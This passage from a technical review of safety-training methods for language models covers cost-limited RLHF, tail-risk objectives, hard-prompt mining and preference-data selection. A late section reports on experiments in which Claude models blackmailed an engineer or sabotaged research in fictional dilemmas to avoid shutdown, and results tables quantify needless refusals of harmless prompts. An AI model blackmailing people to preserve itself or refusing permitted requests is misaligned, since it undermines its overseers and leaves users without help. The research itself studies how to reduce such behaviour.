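Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost on the test prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation, $\tau$ is the limit, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence level. If the model fails, the program returns "No Solution Found," and the developer can keep the old model. At 90% confidence, the method has at most about a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

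In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B at that confidence level, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 runs put the failure rate below about 10%, which is just enough to support the claim. The researchers also trained Llama3.2-3B once for each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee still covers only the average cost. Suppose the test has 4,000 prompts, and half of the responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5. The average is −2.5 and the 90% upper bound is −2.35, so the model passes a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe-or-harmful labels. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls, so a response with a cost below zero isn't necessarily safe.

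They also assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after training, though they note that rare harmful prompts may become more common.

The same kind of test would be more useful if a developer counted each response as a failure or a success and required an upper bound on the failure rate within each dangerous group. Safe responses in one group then could not make up for failures in another.

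### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

A method from March 2026 compares complete cost distributions. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, call it RAD, short for "risk-sensitive alignment via dominance." Sort the costs of a model's responses from lowest to highest, and let $Q(q)$ be the cost a fraction $q$ of the way up the list. The trained model is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any point on the list. The method encourages this by requiring

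$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)^+ \, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The left side adds up the improvements over the reference model, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement required. The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each part of the list counts. Equal weights treat all costs alike, weights only at the high end correspond to CVaR, and gradually rising weights lie between the two.

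This limit still allows large improvements in some places to make up for worse results in others. Its positive part counts places where the trained model is worse as zero instead of subtracting them. Suppose the reference model's responses have a cost of 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, while the trained model's have costs of −20 and 5. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10, which is the $\kappa$ used in the experiments, although the worst half has become worse. The guarantee of lower risk holds only if such reversals disappear. The researchers say these reversals typically shrink toward zero by the end of training.

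Their experiments, with three runs per setting, used Qwen2.5-3B and harmful prompts from a dataset called BeaverTails. By the cost model's judgment, 55% of responses were safe before reinforcement learning and 93% after Safe RLHF. The result for RAD depended on the weights:

| RAD weights | Safe responses, by cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, by GPT-4o-mini | More harmful than Safe RLHF, by GPT-4o-mini |
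|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The last two columns come from HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, and the remaining comparisons were ties. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the benefit came from weighting the tail rather than comparing whole distributions. The CVaR version had the highest share of safe responses, but its advantage on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between runs, and it beat Safe RLHF on helpfulness less than half the time. The version with exponentially rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and did better on HarmBench, which makes it the more promising of the two.

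Like risk-averse RLHF, RAD pools the responses to all prompts. If a rare group lies entirely within the worst tenth, the CVaR version can give it up to ten times its normal weight. A group with a 0.05% share would then have at most 0.5% of the weight, which is still very little.

### When the tail can be reduced without losing performance

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming used simulated robots, rather than language models, to study how often a model can meet a limit on its worst outcomes and still do its task well. The robots earned reward for completing a task and incurred costs for unsafe behavior. The cost budget was 25 per episode, and the researchers ran each trained robot for 100 episodes.

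In one navigation task, robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Under a standard method, their hazard score averaged 19, which was within the limit, but it averaged 139 over the worst ten episodes. The researchers then tried four families of stricter methods, including some that directly penalized the worst episodes, but none brought the worst tenth within the limit. As the penalties grew, the robots nearly stopped earning reward, and the score for the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

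Walking and running tasks with a speed limit gave much better results. On a one-legged hopping task, a standard method averaged a cost of 97 over its worst tenth of episodes. A method that penalized the tail and explored more optimistically reduced this to 1.0, with more than twice the reward. Simpler versions with only one of that method's special features also met the limit on the two tasks where the researchers tried them, so combining the features was not necessary there. In some single runs, a standard method also met the limit when given a lower cost budget.

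Tetteh and Fleming think the difference comes from how often a robot can be both safe and successful. After training with the tail method, 100% of episodes were safe on one running task and 99.5% on a walking task, usually with high reward. On one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe, and on another the safe episodes earned almost no reward. When episodes that are both safe and successful are that rare, a robot trained with a stronger penalty mostly learns to do nothing.

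The explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not prove it. Every success was on a walking or running task and every failure was on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task may be responsible. Each estimate of the tail also comes from only ten episodes.

The study did not test language models. If the same pattern holds for them, a developer could sample responses to a dangerous group of prompts before training and count how many are both safe and useful. If 90% are, a limit mainly has to suppress the other 10%. If only 1% are, a strict limit will probably produce refusals, and the developer should add good answers to the training data before applying the limit.

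### Over-refusal, unreachable limits and scarce samples

The simplest way to meet any of these limits is to refuse. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can count as safe while being unhelpful, and they rely on the reward to discourage it. This works poorly for rare prompts. If refusing reduces helpfulness by 10 points on a group that makes up 0.05% of prompts, the average reward falls by only 0.005, so training does little to push the model toward a better answer.

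A bare refusal may be dangerous for someone who has taken an overdose, yet labelers who check responses for harmful content might well mark it as safe. The cost model would then steer the language model toward a serious failure, so experts should explicitly label refusals on such prompts. Needless refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a separate problem. Peng and colleagues measured helpfulness on their harmful test prompts, but none of their test sets focused on these harmless prompts.

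A limit can also be impossible to meet. Language models normally give every sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so under unrestricted sampling every model has some chance of producing an unsafe response. RePO's multiplier would then keep rising, which is one reason for the cap. At the cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty. With $\lambda = 15$, a response with a cost of 0.1 loses 1.5 points, but it still scores higher than the best safe response if it is more than 1.5 points more helpful.

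Some later methods avoid the moving multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty throughout. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the tradeoff between reward and cost during text generation. Both methods still fail when the limit is unreachable. HC-RLHF can at least report that it found no acceptable model, which is better than releasing one that missed its limit.

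There is also little data on the worst cases. To base each update on 64 responses from the worst tenth, the developer would have to generate 640. If the developer samples only four responses per prompt, the worst tenth is less than one response. With batches of 64 prompts, a group that makes up 0.05% of prompts appears in only about one batch in 32.

Developers can avoid much of this by sampling dangerous prompts more often and giving each dangerous group its own limit and multiplier. In the overdose example, the average positive cost within the group is 5 rather than 0.0025. If every batch contained enough overdose prompts to measure that cost, the group's multiplier would reach the cap of 15 in 28 updates instead of 56,000. This approach requires group labels, and none of the studies above tested it.

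## Mining hard prompts and training on them

Like weights, limits on harm can affect only prompts in the training data. In hard-example mining, developers search for new prompts on which the current model fails, obtain better responses to them, and train the model on those responses. This works well on the kinds of failure found in the search, but other kinds may remain. It can also teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

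### The mining loop

The idea of mining hard examples comes from computer vision. To find the objects in a photograph, a program classifies many small regions, and background regions can outnumber objects by about 70 to 1. Most of the background is easy to recognize, so the program soon has little to learn from it. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) introduced an algorithm that picks out the hard regions automatically during training. The algorithm raised accuracy on standard benchmarks and helped more on larger and more difficult datasets.

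Those photographs come with correct labels, so a high loss is enough to identify a mistake. A prompt has many acceptable responses and usually no label, so mining for a language model takes more steps:

1. Gather candidate prompts from users, experts or an automated search.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Judge the responses and calculate each prompt's failure rate.
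4. Select the prompts that fail most.
5. Obtain a good response to each selected prompt.
6. Add harmless prompts that resemble the selected ones, with helpful responses.
7. Train the model, then test it on failures that someone found by another method.

The number of responses in step 2 determines which failures the search can find. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has a 34% chance of producing a failure in eight responses and a 96% chance in 64.

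As with CVaR, selecting the worst prompts by their measured failure rates overstates how often the model fails on them. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a true failure rate of 10%. A developer samples eight responses to each and selects the prompts with three or more failures. About 38 prompts qualify, and their measured failure rate averages 39%. On fresh responses, that rate will drop to about 10% even if the developer never trains the model. A fair before-and-after comparison therefore needs fresh responses to the selected prompts, sampled before training.

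Good responses can come from the model itself, a stronger model or an expert. The model's own responses cost the least, but a safety classifier may accept a poor response, such as a bare refusal to someone who has taken an overdose.

### Training on the model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested most of this loop in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, using two open Meta models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection that disguises requests with role-play and similar framings, and sampled 64 responses to each. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. They defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of its responses that were judged harmful.

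About half of the prompts never produced a harmful response. Five prompts always produced one from the 8B model, and eight always did from the 3B model. The researchers dropped these because there was no safe response to learn from. That left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. For each prompt, they trained the model to imitate one of its own safe responses, picked at random. The same samples could also supply preference pairs for DPO, with a safe response as chosen and a harmful response as rejected, but the study did not test this.

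Many of the remaining prompts were barely hard. In the easier half for the 8B model, 76% had produced at most three harmful responses out of 64. The main comparison was between training on the hardest half and training on a random half. Prompts in the hardest half had failure rates of at least about 9% for the 8B model and 12.5% for the 3B model. Each prompt had the same target response in both sets, so only the choice of prompts differed. A control set contained the same number of ordinary harmless prompts.

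In two larger sets, the harmful prompts alternated one to one with look-alikes, which had the same kind of framing but asked for something harmless. The targets for the look-alikes were the model's own helpful responses.

The first table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to three sets of test prompts. WildGuardMix is another collection of disguised requests, while ClearHarm contains plainly harmful ones.

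| Training set | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildGuardMix, 8B | ClearHarm, 8B | WildJailbreak, 3B | WildGuardMix, 3B | ClearHarm, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 20.1% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
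| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |

The second table shows how often the same models refused harmless prompts:

| Training set | WildJailbreak look-alikes, 8B | WildGuardMix look-alikes, 8B | Ordinary prompts, 8B | WildJailbreak look-alikes, 3B | WildGuardMix look-alikes, 3B | Ordinary prompts, 3B |
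|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

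When the training data included no harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, training nearly eliminated harmful responses, but the models mostly learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. Choosing the hardest prompts then made little difference, since a model that refuses almost everything has little room to improve.

With look-alikes, training on the hardest half instead of a random half cut harmful responses on WildJailbreak by 2.8 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.4 for the 3B model, but it raised refusals of WildJailbreak's look-alikes by 19 and 13.8 points. If attacks and look-alikes are equally common, the hardest half is the better choice for the 8B model only when a harmful response does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless refusal, and for the 3B model only when it does more than about four times as much.

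The improvement carried over unevenly to WildGuardMix, the other collection of disguised requests. With the hardest half and look-alikes, the 8B model's rate fell by more than half on WildJailbreak but only from 3.2% to 2.9% on WildGuardMix. With the random half, the WildGuardMix rate rose to 4.4%. This may be partly because training on harmless prompts can itself weaken a model's safety. In the control without harmful prompts, the 8B model's rate on ClearHarm rose from 1.1% to 6.8%.

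Gupta and colleagues tested only Llama 3 models and appear to have trained each version once. The three classifiers that selected the safe training responses also scored the tests, so a type of harm that all three miss would remain in the training data and go undetected in the tests. The prompts are hard because someone disguised the request, so the study offers no direct evidence about people in distress who say plainly what has happened to them.

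### How many harmless prompts to add

Two other studies measured the effect of adding harmless prompts. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models that reason at length before they answer. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) retrained a small chat model together with its reward model. The first row below is for the 8B model trained on the hardest half.

| Study | Needless refusals, without and with harmless prompts | Harmful or unsafe responses, without and with |
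|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 83.8% → 49.0% | 2.1% → 5.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 47.7% → 22.3% | 1.0% → 4.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | 19% → 10% | 1% → 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly, but the pattern is the same in each. Needless refusals fell by about half. Safety fell by only 2 to 3 points, but harmful responses became two to four times as common. Gupta and colleagues call their mixed sets "strictly better," which is too strong, because a developer who cares enough about harmful responses could reasonably prefer the model that refuses more.

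Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless training prompts can adjust a model's behavior. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) varies this ratio in TARS, a method that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about safety. The 2,000 harmful prompts included 800 that an automated search had found by attacking the model itself. The harmless prompts were 1,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 ambiguous ones that sound harmful but aren't.

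Early runs trained only on harmful prompts and rewarded safe answers. The reward soon stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too, since a short refusal was enough to earn the full reward. Later runs added harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness. As the share of harmful prompts rose from 10% to 90%, the model became safer and refused more. Including ambiguous prompts lowered refusals without making the model less safe.

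When the researchers trained on the same prompts with DPO or by imitating fixed answers, changing the ratio had little effect on safety. A developer who uses DPO therefore can't assume that adjusting the ratio will change safety much, and should try several ratios.

After TARS, the model also reasoned longer about unclear requests than clear ones, averaging 457 tokens on requests for advice that might call for a professional and 290 on requests for hate speech. The targeted prompts are the part of TARS closest to mining, but the main experiments don't show how much they contributed because none was run without them.

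### Hardest, moderate or easiest first

Sun and colleagues prefer prompts of moderate difficulty. They score a prompt's difficulty $d$ as 1 minus the average reward of several responses and discard prompts that the model already handles well. They sample the rest with weights proportional to

$$e^{-(d-d^*)^2/(2s^2)}$$

where $d^*$ is a target difficulty that depends on the size of the model, and $s$ sets how quickly the weight falls on either side. With a target of 0.5 and $s = 0.1$, for example, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.8 would get about 1% of the weight of one at the target.

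In their test, training on prompts selected this way converged steadily, while training on randomly chosen prompts never did. They compared their selection only with random prompts, though, so the result doesn't show that moderate prompts work better than the hardest ones.

The difference from Gupta and colleagues' approach partly reflects how each model learns. In imitation, the developer supplies a good response, so the model can learn even from prompts it nearly always fails. In GRPO, a prompt gives no useful signal when all its sampled responses fail, as happens with many prompts in Prompt-GDRO's hardest bin. A developer can combine the two by first training the model on written answers to the hardest prompts, then switching to reinforcement learning once it sometimes succeeds.

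SAVeR² also addresses conflicts between new safety training and existing skills. If $g_s$ is the direction that improves safety and $g_r$ the direction that improves reasoning, the method removes the part of $g_s$ that opposes $g_r$:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

The correction changes the safety step only when the safety and reasoning directions conflict. The corrected step then no longer harms reasoning, at least if it is small. In one comparison, leaving out this protection lowered the score on a mathematics test from 93.1% to 90.6%. The correction favors reasoning over safety. To protect rare, dangerous prompts from later training on other tasks, a developer could instead correct the steps for those tasks when they conflict with safety, though Sun and colleagues did not report a test of this.

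A curriculum uses all the data but changes the order. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, applied one to DPO. Their difficulty score compares the untrained model's own response $\hat y$ with the safe and unsafe responses in a preference pair:

$$m = \cos(\hat y, y_c) - \cos(\hat y, y_r)$$

Here $\cos$ measures how similar two responses are in meaning, using numerical representations from another model. A pair with a high $m$ is easy because the model's own response is already similar to the safe one. The method divides the pairs into easy, medium and hard thirds and trains on them in that order. Within each third, it starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model.

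Kumar and colleagues first had to filter their data, keeping only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. In one popular safety dataset, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of two responses. In another, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because the labels mostly reflected helpfulness. Mining on the original labels could have selected many pairs that train a model toward unsafe responses or away from safe ones.

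They then trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed. Compared with ordinary DPO, the curriculum raised accuracy on held-out preference pairs by only 1 to 3 percentage points. But harmful responses on three outside tests fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, averaged over the three models and three runs of each. The success rate of five jailbreak methods fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero.

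The study also reports results for rare types of harm, defined as those that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together, these types accounted for 14% of training prompts and 39% of test prompts.

| Type of harm | Harmful responses, ordinary DPO | Harmful responses, curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks (2.1% of training) | 24.2% | 3.8% |

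Kumar and colleagues point out that the rare categories improved most, by 22 points compared with 12 for the common ones. But both groups improved by about three-quarters in relative terms, and the model still fails 1.7 times as often on the rare categories. The curriculum made the model safer overall without particularly favoring rare harms, though 22 points is still a large gain for someone who wants fewer failures on rare prompts.

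It is less clear why it worked. The gradual admission of harder pairs gives them less practice. If the pool starts empty and grows with the square root of training time, and the program samples evenly from it, the number of times it draws a pair at difficulty rank $d$ (0 for the easiest, 1 for the hardest), relative to even sampling throughout, is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{du}{\sqrt u} = 2(1-d)$$

The schedule gives the hardest tenth of the pairs only about a tenth of their usual training. Used alone, in a single stage, it lowered harmful responses by 9.7 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method. A version with three stages and new reference models, but random order within each stage, lowered them by about 4.5 points. Spending less time on the hardest pairs may therefore have helped, perhaps because some hard preference pairs do more harm than good.

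### When the reward model fails too

Mining can backfire if the reward model makes the same mistake as the language model. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a mined prompt, and the reward model gives the one harmful response a score of 2 and the three safe ones a score of 1. Only the harmful response then gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, and mining more such prompts makes the problem worse.

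ARES, the method by Liang and colleagues, looks for failures in both models. A third model writes deceptive prompts by combining topics, speakers, purposes and styles, together with a harmful and a safe response to each. The program then checks whether the language model responds harmfully and whether the reward model scores harmful content too highly. It uses the results as follows:

| Language model | Reward model | What ARES retrains |
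|---|---|---|
| Responds safely | Scores harm too highly | Reward model |
| Responds harmfully | Scores harm low | Language model |
| Responds harmfully | Scores harm too highly | Both, starting with the reward model |

When a combination of components exposes a failure, ARES uses those components and related ones more often, with a cap so that none dominates. Compared with a search that uses all components equally, this adaptive search raised the share of safe responses after repair from 88% to 95% on HarmBench.

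The researchers applied ARES to Qwen3-1.7B, after an initial round of RLHF for helpfulness, and compared it with the same two-stage repair using a general safety dataset:

| Test | Before repair | General data, 10,800 pairs | ARES, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe responses, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
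| Refused harmless prompts, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Repairing the reward model seems to have helped. When the researchers retrained only the language model on 3,000 mined prompts, 86% of its responses on HarmBench were safe. When they repaired both models using only 2,000 examples, 91% were safe.

A second search then found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. It used the same method as the first, so the drop is better evidence about the failures ARES can find than about failures in general, although Liang and colleagues take it as evidence that ARES removed most of the failures anyone could find. The gains on public tests are more convincing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss rare cases and failures in long conversations.

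### Failures missing from the records

A search that starts from past failures cannot find a kind of failure that has never come up. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to fill such gaps for a safety monitor, a model that checks each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. Recorded runs of agents using software tools contain few examples of some violations, such as those prompted by a misleading message from another agent.

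In each round of data collection, language models write new tasks for the categories in which the monitor makes mistakes and for those with too few examples. Every unsafe run gets a harmless counterpart with the same goal and beginning but one decisive difference, such as a permission or a recipient, and a reviewing model checks both runs. A similar pair for a chatbot might be two questions about the same drug dose, one from a nurse checking a chart and one from someone who has just swallowed the pills.

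Gu and colleagues report that adding these cases helped the monitor catch more violations without blocking more harmless runs. They also used its false alarms. When the monitor repeatedly flags harmless actions for the same reason, it writes a rule explaining why such actions are acceptable. They use the rule in training only if it would allow at least half of the sampled false alarms and none of the known violations used to check it.

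The monitor was tested on 327 pairs of runs, each with a safe and an unsafe run of the same task. The original model, Qwen3-4B, judged both runs correctly in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both in 55%. The share of pairs judged correctly was 68.2% before the training step that used detailed feedback and the false-alarm rules, and 75.5% after all the training. Counting correct pairs is a good way to test any repair trained on mined prompts, because a model can't score well by refusing everything or allowing everything.

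### Whether a repair generalizes

Anthropic's experience shows that correcting a model's behavior on a test can leave the underlying problem unfixed. Its researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how the company tried to correct this in *Teaching Claude Why*.

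They began with the obvious remedy, which was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on responses in which it behaved well. They also tried a quite different dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

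| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training only on examples of good behavior helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely matched the test. Adding the reasons for the behavior helped far more. The advice data matched the best result with 1/28 as much text. Its quality depended mainly on one step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

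The models differed more on a separate automated audit that covered many kinds of misbehavior. Training on similar dilemmas did not improve the results, and the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

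Teaching general principles also improved behavior on a test that the training did not target. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the advantage of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

The researchers warn that training directly on a test can stop it from detecting a problem that continues elsewhere. They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. Their experiments show that success on prompts like the training prompts is weak evidence of a broader repair. The experiments concern an AI's own conduct in fictional scenarios, so they don't show that ethical advice or stories would improve responses to an overdose.

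A developer who has mined overdose prompts can check for this with three test sets. The first contains new wordings of the mined situations. The second contains overdose prompts that experts wrote without seeing the mined ones. The third covers a related emergency that was not in the new training data, such as a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. If the model improves only on the first set, that suggests it has learned just the particular cases. If it also improves on the second, the improvement probably covers overdoses more generally. Results on the third set show whether it extends to other emergencies.

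## Deciding which hard preference pairs to keep

Mining adds hard prompts to the training data, but several studies have found that chat models improve when developers remove the hardest preference pairs. Others report gains from keeping those pairs, or from training almost entirely on them. A developer with a few hundred difficult pairs about overdoses needs to know whether any of these findings applies to that data.

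### Dropping the pairs with the highest held-out loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether some pairs are consistently harder than others. They trained each of four models ten times with DPO on different samples of data, and recorded when the model began to consistently rank each of 300 test pairs correctly. The models reached this point for the pairs in much the same order in every run.

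Following every pair through training takes a lot of compute, so they switched to a cheaper measure, which is a pair's loss under a model that has not trained on it. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the data into two random halves and train a copy of the model on each with DPO.
2. Use each copy to compute the DPO loss on the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
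4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train the original model on them from easiest to hardest.

The main test used UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 pairs built from GPT-4's ratings of other models' responses. Selective DPO kept the easiest half of the pairs. The researchers then ran AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the evaluated model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

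| Model and measure | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The paper reports win-rate gains of 9–16 percentage points. After controlling for length, the gains are smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor long responses. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

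Wrong labels could explain why the hardest pairs make the model worse. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset, but these pairs still made the model worse. This is weaker evidence against wrong labels than it seems, because reversing every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. In a second test, they reversed only the labels that a reward model disputed, which raised the win rate by about half a point. That is better evidence, although a reward model may also be unreliable on hard pairs.

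The published examples suggest that pairs are difficult for different reasons. Pairs of intermediate difficulty had correct labels but involved long arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Of the three pairs with the highest loss, two appeared to have wrong labels. In one of these, the user wanted punctuation added to a phrase. The rejected response did this, while the chosen one went on to describe the Pacific coast at length.

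Gao and colleagues suggest that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 higher-quality pairs, with ten runs per size, and fitted a curve to the results. The best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for the 3B model to 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

### Dropping difficult prompts

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* reports a similar pattern for whole prompts. In this kind of self-play, the model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst to form a preference pair. The study ranked prompts by the mean reward of ten responses.

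Tulu-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts and 29.5% when trained on the same number of easier ones. Training it on only the easiest 30% gave 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model of the same size, did about as well with the hardest quarter (34.3%) as with an equal number of easier prompts (34.8%). A model's prior training therefore seems to matter as well as its size.

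The researchers also tried to make the difficult prompts useful by taking the chosen responses from a 70B model. The win rate stayed at 34.4% in one version and fell to 26.1% in another. They conclude that the smaller model's capacity was the limit. The 70B model's answers may instead have been too unlike anything the smaller model would write.

### Focal loss and its reversal

A developer can also keep every pair but weight them differently. Focal loss, a method from computer vision, gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reversed this in *FocalPO*, giving less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. They cite earlier findings that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly at the start, even though it gives them the most weight.

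Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the probability that the model assigns to the labeled ranking of a pair with margin $m$. The DPO loss is $-\log p$, and the two variants multiply it by different factors:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad L_{\text{FocalPO}} = -p^{\gamma}\log p$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the change. A pair's weight in the update, which is $1-p$ for DPO, becomes

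$$w_{\text{focal}} = (1-p)^{\gamma}\,(1-p-\gamma p\log p), \qquad w_{\text{FocalPO}} = p^{\gamma}\,(1-p)\,(1+\gamma\log p)$$

The table compares a pair that the model ranks wrongly ($p = 0.1$) with one that it ranks correctly ($p = 0.9$), using the values of $\gamma$ from the experiments:

| Loss | Weight at $p = 0.1$ | Weight at $p = 0.9$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.02 | 0.019 | 52 |
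| FocalPO, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 0.71 | 0.099 | 7 |

FocalPO favors correct rankings only relative to DPO. The misranked pair still has seven times the influence of the other. A pair's weight rises as $p$ falls to about 0.1, then declines to about half of DPO's weight at $p = 0.001$.

This small change raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. Focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ did worse than DPO. The researchers take this as support for concentrating on pairs the model already ranks correctly, but the focal loss change was much larger. At $\gamma = 0.05$, focal loss would have raised the ratio only from 9 to 9.7. The experiment therefore shows that strongly emphasizing misranked pairs can hurt, as expected from DRO's amplification of wrong labels, but it didn't test a mild emphasis.

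### Keeping the hard pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They calculate each pair's margin with a separate Llama-3 model already trained on preferences, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that a pair with a margin near zero produces a larger update than one with a large positive margin.

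However, the method starts with the pairs that have the most negative margins, where the scoring model rates the rejected response furthest above the preferred one. Those pairs could be valuable corrections or labeling errors. The theoretical argument excludes them as undesirable.

The researchers trained Tulu-3-8B with DPO on four datasets. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
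|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

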